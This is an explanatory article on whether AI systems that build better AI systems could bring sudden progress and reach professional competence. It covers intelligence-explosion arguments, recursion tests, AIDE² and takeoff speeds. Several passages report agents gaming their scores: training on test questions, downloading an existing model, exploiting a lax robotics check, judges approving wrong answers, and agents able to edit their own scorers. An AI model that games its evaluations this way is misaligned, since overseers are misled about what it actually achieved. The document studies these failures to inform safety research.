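# Whether machine-learning models that build better models could emerge suddenly and reach professional competence

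## How models are built and where the idea of self-building models came from

Automated machine-learning research is the use of AI systems, instead of people, to design, train or test machine-learning models. If the resulting systems are better at this work, each round can help the next, and researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The loop was a thought experiment for most of its history, but parts of it are now ordinary practice. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that several leading AI companies report that AI writes most of their new code, although no company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

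People often conflate two questions about models that build better models. The first is whether they could make AI capability jump or would only bring gradual, perhaps accelerating, progress. The second is whether automated research can match the work of skilled human professionals. These questions can have different answers, because an AI system could match a good researcher and still produce only steady progress. Both answers depend on how people build models today.

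### What goes into a model

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Almost all leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training means showing the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, changing the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times.

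Developers train a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). By early 2026, the computing for one leading model cost roughly $500 million.

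A better model can come from more compute (the computing power that trains and runs it), more or better data, or better algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the methods for training it. A better algorithm reaches the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that each year, compute for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 5, training data by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by between 2 and 6.

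Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, combine hardware and algorithms into a single figure in *From AGI to ASI*. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of every chip. They multiply these factors to get 11.25, round it down to 10, and call the result the yearly growth in "effective compute". This growth is equivalent to the world's stock of AI chips increasing tenfold a year with no change in the algorithms. All three factors are uncertain, which makes their product more uncertain than any one of them.

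An improved algorithm is useful as soon as someone runs the new code. AI can also help design chips, but adding more of them requires factories, electricity and a great deal of money. A self-improvement loop inside an AI company would therefore work mainly through software progress, which means getting more capability from the same compute through better algorithms, data and training methods.

### The research cycle

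Suppose a researcher suspects that a model's training data contain too many near-copies of the same documents, and wants to know whether removing them would help. A full training run costs too much for testing a hunch, so the researcher designs an experiment with two small models, identical except that one learns from the cleaned data. Someone then writes one program to find and delete the near-copies and another to train both models and test them on the same problems. Someone also starts the runs and makes sure that neither crashes.

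To interpret the results, the researcher first checks that the gap between the models is bigger than the ordinary variation between runs of the same recipe. The gap also has to hold up when both models are ten times larger, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one. If the idea passes both checks, the team adds it to the recipe for the next large training run, along with other ideas that have passed, and the researcher moves on to another question.

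This work is slow and expensive. Research and development takes up most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it can take a long time to find out whether a supposed improvement was real.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a July 2025 workshop with researchers from the leading companies, forecasters and policy experts, describes two kinds of job in the development cycle. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. In practice the roles overlap. A small study that the report draws on divided the work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying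 other people's work. Full automation would mean AI systems doing all of this, including choosing what to work on.

Most rounds of model development bring small gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes progress as largely a matter of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas as big as the transformer, the network design that today's language models use, arrive years apart. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the view that its product can do most of the work, but the two accounts agree, and they bear on both whether self-building models could reach professional competence and whether they could emerge suddenly. If progress is mostly incremental, people can specify and hand over much of the work, and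 a single result rarely moves the field forward by years.

### Agents

Agents made it practical to hand the work over. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as running a program, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's next input. In the example above, an agent could write the code that removes near-copies, run it, read the error message, correct the mistake and start again without human help.

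Anthropic describes how work at the company changed over about five years. Up to 2023, its staff wrote everything themselves. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could edit whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

Coding is the most visible use of AI in building models, but companies also use models to filter training data and grade answers, which people once had to do. One company employee at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments (practice settings for training future models), far more than he could have made by himself.

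### From Good's machine to the automated laboratory

The worry that machines might overtake people quickly goes back at least to Alan Turing. In 1951 he wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the line in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, and credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing a specific mechanism in 1959. The version everyone cites is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. (Some authors date it to 1964. A footnote that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces gives May of that year for the amended draft, which grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963.)

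Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes this passage and describes the repetition that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

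The passage is a small part of a paper mostly about how brains and machines might represent meaning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks like a good guess now. He declined to predict what principles its successors would use. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which was too early. Vernor Vinge repeated that forecast in a later essay on the technological singularity, which The Decoder quotes.

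In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that Good's process could happen across many systems rather than in a single machine that rewrites its own code. AI research consists of tasks. If advances in AI let people automate human tasks one after another, and the unautomated parts of AI research are human tasks, then advances in AI will gradually automate AI research. Drexler takes the first premise as a hypothesis, and a sceptic can reject it. In his account, no system has to modify itself, because stable systems build other stable systems, much as software teams use one program to write another.

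Drexler could already point to programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and training algorithms. People still had to decide where the programs should search, and he expected that to continue for some time. He also thought a fixation on full automation would distract people from the nearer effect of partial automation speeding up further automation.

This is much closer to what has happened since. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI was not yet improving itself but was at the stage where it "improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

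An automated laboratory can begin with systems that are merely competent at parts of AI research, whereas Good's machine had to beat every human at everything before the process could begin. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI would speed up that research considerably even if it were no better at the work than people, because a company could run many fast copies of it.

### The argument in four premises

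In its modern form the argument for an intelligence explosion rests on four premises:

1. AI systems can reach professional competence at machine-learning research.
2. Their work yields systems that are better at that same research.
3. Returns are high enough for gains to compound instead of fading.
4. Compute, experiments and remaining human work do not hold the loop back.

If all four are true, AI capability would rise very fast.

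The first two premises follow almost directly from Good's definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, and a better machine of that kind would presumably be a better designer too. For the third and fourth premises, Good offers only the word "unquestionably". Someone who starts from today's systems has to argue for every premise separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that evidence that AI assists research does not establish that better AI reinforces this assistance, still less that the process could sustain itself.

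The second premise does not follow from the first. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that research agents typically improve the efficiency of what they produce, such as the cost of training or running a model, but not the efficiency of the research process itself. Making a training program run twice as fast is valuable, and the savings might pay for more agents, but it does not necessarily make the next agent a better researcher.

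Invented numbers can illustrate the third premise. If each round of automated research makes AI systems 50% more productive at research, then after ten rounds they are about 58 times as productive as at the start. But if good ideas get harder to find, so that the gain halves each round (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), productivity levels off at about 2.4 times the starting level. Toner and colleagues call this sort of outcome a "fizzle", in which AI research becomes increasingly automated but capabilities still plateau.

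The fourth premise concerns the parts of the cycle that better software cannot speed up. As Genewein and colleagues point out, digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for large experiments to finish. They would also have to wait for factories to make better chips. Some human tasks may resist automation and slow the whole cycle, or further progress may keep requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such limits in a mathematical model of the whole development process. In that model, only part of each potential gain may remain at the end of the process, and an improvement in AI speeds up research only after a delay.

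The argument does not imply a jump, even if all four premises are granted. In the compounding example above, capability grows by half in every round, so no round stands out from the one before it. If each round took a month instead of a year, the same 58-fold rise would take ten months instead of ten years, but capability would still pass through every level on the way up. Forethought shows that growth can even outpace every exponential curve without heading for infinity at a fixed date. A discontinuity, by contrast, is a single step well above the earlier trend, worth years of progress at the old rate. Expecting one requires a further reason, such as a discovery that adds as much capability as many ordinary ones, or a threshold beyond which existing abilities suddenly become much more useful. Long after Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom offered reasons of this kind.

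## What it means for a model to build a better model

Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, also used a strict definition of recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he defined it in 2001 and 2007 as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than just its performance on tasks. Self-improvement of this kind is the second premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion, and it is hard to establish partly because people use "AI that builds AI" to mean four quite different things.

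The oldest form of model-building by machine is automated tuning, in which a person chooses a set of possible designs (how many layers, how wide, how quickly the weights change) and a program tries them out. An AI can also improve another model without changing itself, for instance by writing faster training code for it. Or it can improve itself by changing its own weights or its harness, which is the code, instructions, tools and memory that turn a language model into an agent. Recursive self-improvement also requires the changed version to be better than the old one at making further improvements. An agent that rewrites its own instructions may not meet this requirement, because it may solve more problems without getting any better at writing instructions.

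### The recursion test

A fairly direct test can show whether the new version of a system is better than the old one at improving other systems. Each version gets a copy of the same third system and equal resources to improve it. Evaluators then score the two copies on tasks that played no part in the work. If the new version's copy scores higher by more than chance would explain, the new version is the better improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this a swap test.

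Scores that rise from round to round don't by themselves show that a model has become better at improving other models, as a small example from Chen and colleagues illustrates. Two systems, A and B, both score zero, but A is hard to improve and B is easy. Any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally able. In an ordinary run, the improver and the system it works on change together, so the run may never test two improvers on the same system, and a longer run of the same kind doesn't fix this. Rising scores can also understate a new improver's ability, because a system near its maximum score will gain little even from a much better improver.

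Many research teams instead make a weaker comparison by running the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the whole run. But the two runs soon contain different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate how good a late improver is compared with an early one.

Even a clear pass on a swap test would be evidence of only one step of improvement. Chen and colleagues ask that claims of compounding gains be supported by repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage grows. Whether that advantage grows faster than new ideas become harder to find would still depend on the returns to research.

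### From architecture search to agents that edit their own code

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one neural network to propose designs for another, a method called neural architecture search. They trained each proposed network on a standard set of small images and used its accuracy as the first network's reward. After 12,800 designs, the best network was 0.09 percentage points more accurate than the previous best model of a similar type, and slightly faster. The first network learned to propose better designs, but people had chosen the building blocks, the training procedure and the score, and the winning networks did not go on to propose designs themselves. Later work in AutoML, the wider effort to automate such choices, left fewer of them to people. AutoML-Zero (2020), for instance, searched over whole learning programs instead of network designs.

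AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, comes closer to a closed loop. It learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Training on these games changed its weights, and the stronger player then produced better games to learn from, so each version helped to make the next. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of self-improving systems, counts this as a lasting and autonomous improvement loop within a fixed game. But people wrote the rules, the reward for winning and the training procedure, and AlphaZero could not change any of them. Its training made it superhuman at board games but did not make it better at designing learning programs.

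AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an example of an AI that improves another model. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to write variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. Engineers gave it code that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It found a version that ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A model therefore helped build its successor in production, but only by making training slightly faster.

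The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are generally impractical, so the Darwin version tests its changes instead. The changed agents go into an archive, and the system picks agents from it to modify in later rounds. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent's underlying language model stayed frozen, and the researchers chose the benchmark and the selection rules.

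This is arguably recursive because editing one's own code is a coding task, so a better coder should be a better self-editor. That is plausible but not guaranteed. Chen and colleagues point to later work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's own benchmark score could diverge from its descendants' performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine itself made the weaker kind of comparison, between an improver that was free to change and one that was frozen.

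A-Evolve-Training (2026) worked on training instead of the harness. Over four rounds, it tried different ways of training a 30-billion-parameter language model and used the results to plan its next experiments. The model's benchmark results improved slightly, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The loop included a public leaderboard that the system did not control. Chen and colleagues report that the metric guiding development reached record highs without improvement on the external target, and that the system's developers do not consider the result recursive self-improvement.

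### AIDE² and its eight-day run

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is the most thorough attempt so far to meet the stricter definition. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) dates the first announcement to July 14, 2026, and presents the system as the first real evidence of self-improving AI. The September paper *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes the same system, the same eight days of autonomous work, and the same comparison with an agent that engineers had refined for two years.

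AIDE² runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a task with a measurable score, such as training a model to make accurate predictions, and tries solutions until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent reads the inner agent's code and past results, then rewrites the code. The new version replaces the old one only if its solutions score higher on data the inner agent never sees. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, puzzles like those in programming contests, and the design of harnesses for other agents. Weco set the tasks, budgets and scoring. The language models stayed the same throughout, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one, so any gain had to come from the rewritten code.

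Strictly speaking, the main run shows an AI improving another AI of very similar design, rather than itself. Throughout the eight days, Weco's own human-built agent served as the outer agent and did all the editing. Each accepted version only became the code that this agent edited in the next round.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven became new best versions. The score on the hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the human-built agent's 0.749. One further run produced two new best versions, and another produced four.

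Seven accepted rewrites out of 99 are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. Suppose that none of the rewrites made any difference and that the scores varied only by chance. The second version tested would have a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Chen and colleagues add up these fractions and get an average of 4.2 apparent improvements from 99 useless rewrites. Their calculation assumes independent errors, which real loops don't have, but it explains why results on other tasks matter more than the number of accepted rewrites.

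Weco tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in selection: programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research codebases and weather forecasting. The final version, AIDE85, named for the step that produced it, matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. Progress wasn't steady, since the earlier AIDE47 did better than AIDE85 on two of them. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. In all three attempts, both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the forecasting model's numerical methods, while the original and human-built agents came close in one attempt at most. This was a single task, but overfitting to the selection benchmark can't easily explain the result.

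The changes would look familiar to an engineer. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and reread the full history of its work at every step. AIDE85 switches between five strategies, branches off when one stops helping, and reads short summaries instead of the full history. The summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which can leave money for more attempts under a fixed budget. Some of the new code did nothing useful. For example, a rule meant to guard against lucky scores never changed which solution the agent picked.

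Weco also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on AI chips, and they could see only how fast each program ran in isolation. Weco then put the programs into real training code to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent gamed the measure in 55% of cases, AIDE47 in 39% and AIDE85 in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The rate fell from the original agent to AIDE85 even though nobody had selected for less reward hacking. Weco couldn't identify which rewrites were responsible, although one of them added a reminder that hidden data would decide the final score.

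The last experiment, called the "ignition test", tested recursion. Weco had AIDE47 rewrite a copy of itself in the outer loop, while the human-built agent rewrote an identical copy. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE47 as the improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE47 seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Weco calls the result inconclusive.

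AIDE² therefore did not pass the recursion test, though three runs on each side could easily have missed a modest difference. Both averages were also close to the original run's 0.778. If those tasks left little room for improvement, a better improver would have been hard to detect. The test compared AIDE47 with the agent that had produced it, not with the version from which it descended. That comparison is sensible because an accelerating loop needs agents that are better improvers than the agents that made them, but it leaves open whether AIDE47 had become a better improver than its own ancestor.

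### Systems that passed in small settings

Few other studies have run this test. Chen and colleagues searched for papers up to October 17, 2026 and found 90 studies that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim to have produced a better improver and 23 of those offer some related comparison, but only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. The newer improver did better in three of the four, and results were mixed in the other.

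*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest pass, a system called MetaRSI built around a single language model. The model carries out every step in the loop, editing its own training data, harness and weights, and a higher level revises how it proposes those edits. Starting from the same released system, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The gain can't have come from a stronger model, because none took part. But the tests covered only code and science questions with fixed answers, and a single comparison can't show whether a third improver would have done better still.

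The other cases are less clear. STOP (2024) is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and its developers applied it to itself. The improved version did better with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so the result depended on the abilities of a language model that STOP didn't change. In a system called MASS, the newer improver also did better, but the gains were in scores given by AI judges, while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

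*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has shown reliable acceleration. The second premise therefore holds for a few narrow systems but has not been shown for anything resembling a whole AI laboratory.

Part of the gap lies in what the loop can change. Huxiu notes that most agents on AI4AI-Bench, a test of algorithm design, still do not change the core learning algorithm. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) goes further than rewriting the harness and uses records of earlier searches to train the model that proposes new programs. It calls this "meta-evolution" and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a sustained loop in which every upgraded system improves the process that produces its successors.

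### Why the scorer matters so much

An improvement loop may try hundreds of changes and needs a way to decide which to keep. Asking an expert each time would be slow, so nearly all loops rely on a check that a machine can run. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% used a target such as a test suite or an answer key. In a separate count of 55 working loops, 53 relied on exact answers, executable tests, simulation, or reproducing a known result. Law had one narrow loop, and history and philosophy had none, even though models answer questions in those subjects well.

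The loop then keeps whatever raises the score. Usually that is a real improvement, at least at first. But if the score has a flaw, a change that exploits the flaw looks like progress, and the next round builds on that change. In a recursive loop the damage could spread further, because the flawed version would also propose, and perhaps judge, later changes.

A program meant to improve itself can raise its score without getting better at its task. In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and rated its own rules for solving problems. One rule earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports similar behavior on PostTrainBench, where agents must train a language model. Some agents trained it on the test questions, and others skipped the training and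 downloaded an existing model.

Such a failure can go on for a long time, as it did in a robotics experiment that Chen and colleagues describe. The loop accepted a new skill only after several checks, including one on a separate task. But the evaluator counted a reach as successful if the robot got within a certain distance of the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance. The loop kept accepting changes, but after 123 rounds the robot had never completed the task it was meant to learn.

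Using another AI as the judge doesn't necessarily help. In a self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou (2026), a model's own judge approved 72% of its answers at the start and 94% at the end, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, as did a strict panel of three.

Gaming and real progress can also appear in the same experiment. Anthropic asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The score was the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that a method recovered. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also gamed their scores in ways the researchers had not anticipated. They improved how another model learns, but people had to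 choose the measure and check for gaming.

The usual precautions are to hide the final test, keep the scoring code out of the agent's reach, and check the finished system on tasks that nobody used to select it. AIDE² followed most of this advice, but its loop still modified part of its own scoring. One scoring script failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and AIDE85 included a patch for it. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can edit its scorer can also use that access to cheat. More fundamentally, all these precautions depend on someone knowing what a correct result looks like, which is easy when measuring a program's speed and much harder when judging the value of a research idea.

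### Five levels of control and Bentley's objection

A group of 35 Chinese researchers, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory among others, proposed a scale for such systems in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which appeared on September 10, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) gives the levels as follows:

1. The AI carries out improvements that people designed.
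2. It finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It decides how to adapt after its release.
5. It redesigns the improvement process itself.

The group placed 491 papers on this scale, with 75.4% at the lowest two levels and 5.9%, about 29 papers, at the top. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond the task at hand and passes to successor systems, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers doesn't qualify. The researchers gave no timetable.

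The levels describe who makes the decisions, not whether the decisions get better. A system could redesign its improvement process every day, make it worse each time, and still be at Level 5. It could also be at Level 5 while people set its goals, protect its tests and veto its releases. So 5.9% is not the share of systems that have achieved recursive self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, which only something like the swap test can establish.

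Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments of this kind lead to full recursive self-improvement. According to UA.News, he told Live Science that systems which improve through feedback have existed for decades. Examples include reinforcement learning and evolutionary computation, which generates variations of a solution and keeps the fittest. He considers it far harder to create an AI that conducts research by itself, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

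He is right about the history, and A-Evolve-Training, which the same article discusses, does little to challenge his view. AIDE² challenges it more. Neural architecture search rearranged parts that its programmers had listed in advance, whereas the outer agent in AIDE² read another agent's code, wrote new search and memory methods for it, and produced an agent that also worked on weather forecasting. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, likewise argues that current AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and sustained work make recursive self-improvement plausible, though it was an abstract idea until recently.

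The better reply is Drexler's point that no single system has to do everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people, automated tests and computing infrastructure as possible parts of a recursive loop. AI systems that made each generation of models better at AI research would therefore qualify even if people still designed and built the chips.

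## What would count as sudden

Even if an improvement loop passed every recursion test, people could still disagree about whether AI progress had become sudden, because they use the word differently. Some mean a discontinuity, or jump, in progress. Others mean an acceleration, a rise in the rate of progress with or without a jump. Sometimes a model seems sudden only to people outside the company that built it, because they never saw the models leading up to it.

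Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on some test. If one model scores 30 points above the trend line, that is a discontinuity equal to three years of progress. If the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20, progress has accelerated, though no single model stands out. If the company releases nothing for two years and then releases its latest model, the public sees a 20-point jump, but the trend hasn't changed. Secrecy alone can't raise a model's score above the old trend line, but it can hide an acceleration until the next release looks like a discontinuity.

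### Measuring a jump in years

A 30-point jump means little unless we know how fast the score was rising before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) therefore measures jumps in years of earlier progress. In its worked example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

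AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100 years. It calls a jump robust if the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, which is a matter of judgment.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 historical trends. Twenty had at least one substantial jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The large, robust jumps all came from only ten events, including the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons are the starkest case. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

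These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes a rougher look at 50 technologies and estimates that about four (8%) would show a large, robust jump, compared with 32% in the AI Impacts survey. Its author suspects that even 8% is too high.

The survey included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current era of neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. So an invention can transform a field without being a discontinuity by this measure, although two trends are too few to show that AI progress is generally smooth.

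Jumps and accelerations often came together. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

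The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the earlier data also fit a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, an AI model can be far above a straight-line trend but exactly on an accelerating one.

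### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Researchers call the transition to extremely powerful AI "takeoff" and have long argued about its speed. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

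Even this slow takeoff would be much faster than current economic growth. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, or less than 3% growth a year, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. On Bostrom's scale, a four-year transition would count as moderate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

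Anyone can check Christiano's definition against economic statistics, but a fast takeoff by that definition is not the same as a discontinuity in AI capability. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the example of an AI sector that grows steadily but is too small to matter until it overtakes the rest of the economy. World output might then double in one year without first doubling in four, even though AI capability had never jumped. Conversely, a sudden advance in AI might not produce a fast takeoff if companies took years to put it to use.

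### How steady improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task has 500 steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. If an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on 500 steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 8% | 138 steps |
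| 99.9% | 61% | 693 steps |

The same improvement, from the top row to the bottom one, raises reliability by less than one percentage point, cuts mistakes to a tenth, lets the system manage tasks ten times longer, and raises success on the 500-step task about ninetyfold. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see the system go from useless to fairly good, even if its mistakes had become rarer at a steady pace.

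Real agents can recover from some mistakes, for instance by running their code and reading the error message. In this simple model, an agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects half of those mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.5% of steps right. Better self-correction could produce the same apparent leap even if the agent got no better at individual steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

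Researchers had this argument about language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

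Another of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design, so the earlier failure did not reflect a permanent limit.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the leaps came mainly from the scoring. An addition problem with a five-digit answer is like a five-step task, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly right answers, scores improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions, because a very low success rate can look like zero on a short test, and found that even the smallest model did better than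 chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures that give either full marks or nothing.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains, and had shown that small models were improving on a finer measure while their test scores stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because some leaps occurred on tasks where a model only has to choose between a few answers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports two further replies. Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, and Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that the new analysis still couldn't predict which measures would show a leap, or when.

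Later work found that some of the leaps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two large multiple-choice exams, scores began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. The threshold remained under two continuous measures, one of which Schaeffer and colleagues had used.

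Chance also affects whether and when an ability emerges. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting values. Near the model size at which an ability emerges, the runs tended to split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed small models through training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to.

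These results conflict less than the original dispute suggests. If larger models are more likely to acquire an ability, the average over many runs rises smoothly with model size, even though each run either acquires the ability or doesn't. A company that trains one very large model could therefore see a sudden jump that would not appear in the average of a hundred such runs.

There is weaker evidence that AI as a whole could improve suddenly. Most of these sudden gains are on single tasks, and they appear as model size or training increases rather than over calendar time. If individual abilities appear suddenly but at different times, an average over many tasks could still rise smoothly.

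### When a threshold matters anyway

Wei's reply about arithmetic applies to useful work more generally. A customer who needs a working program gets little from one that is 95% right, so smooth improvement in the underlying score may not matter much if the value comes all at once.

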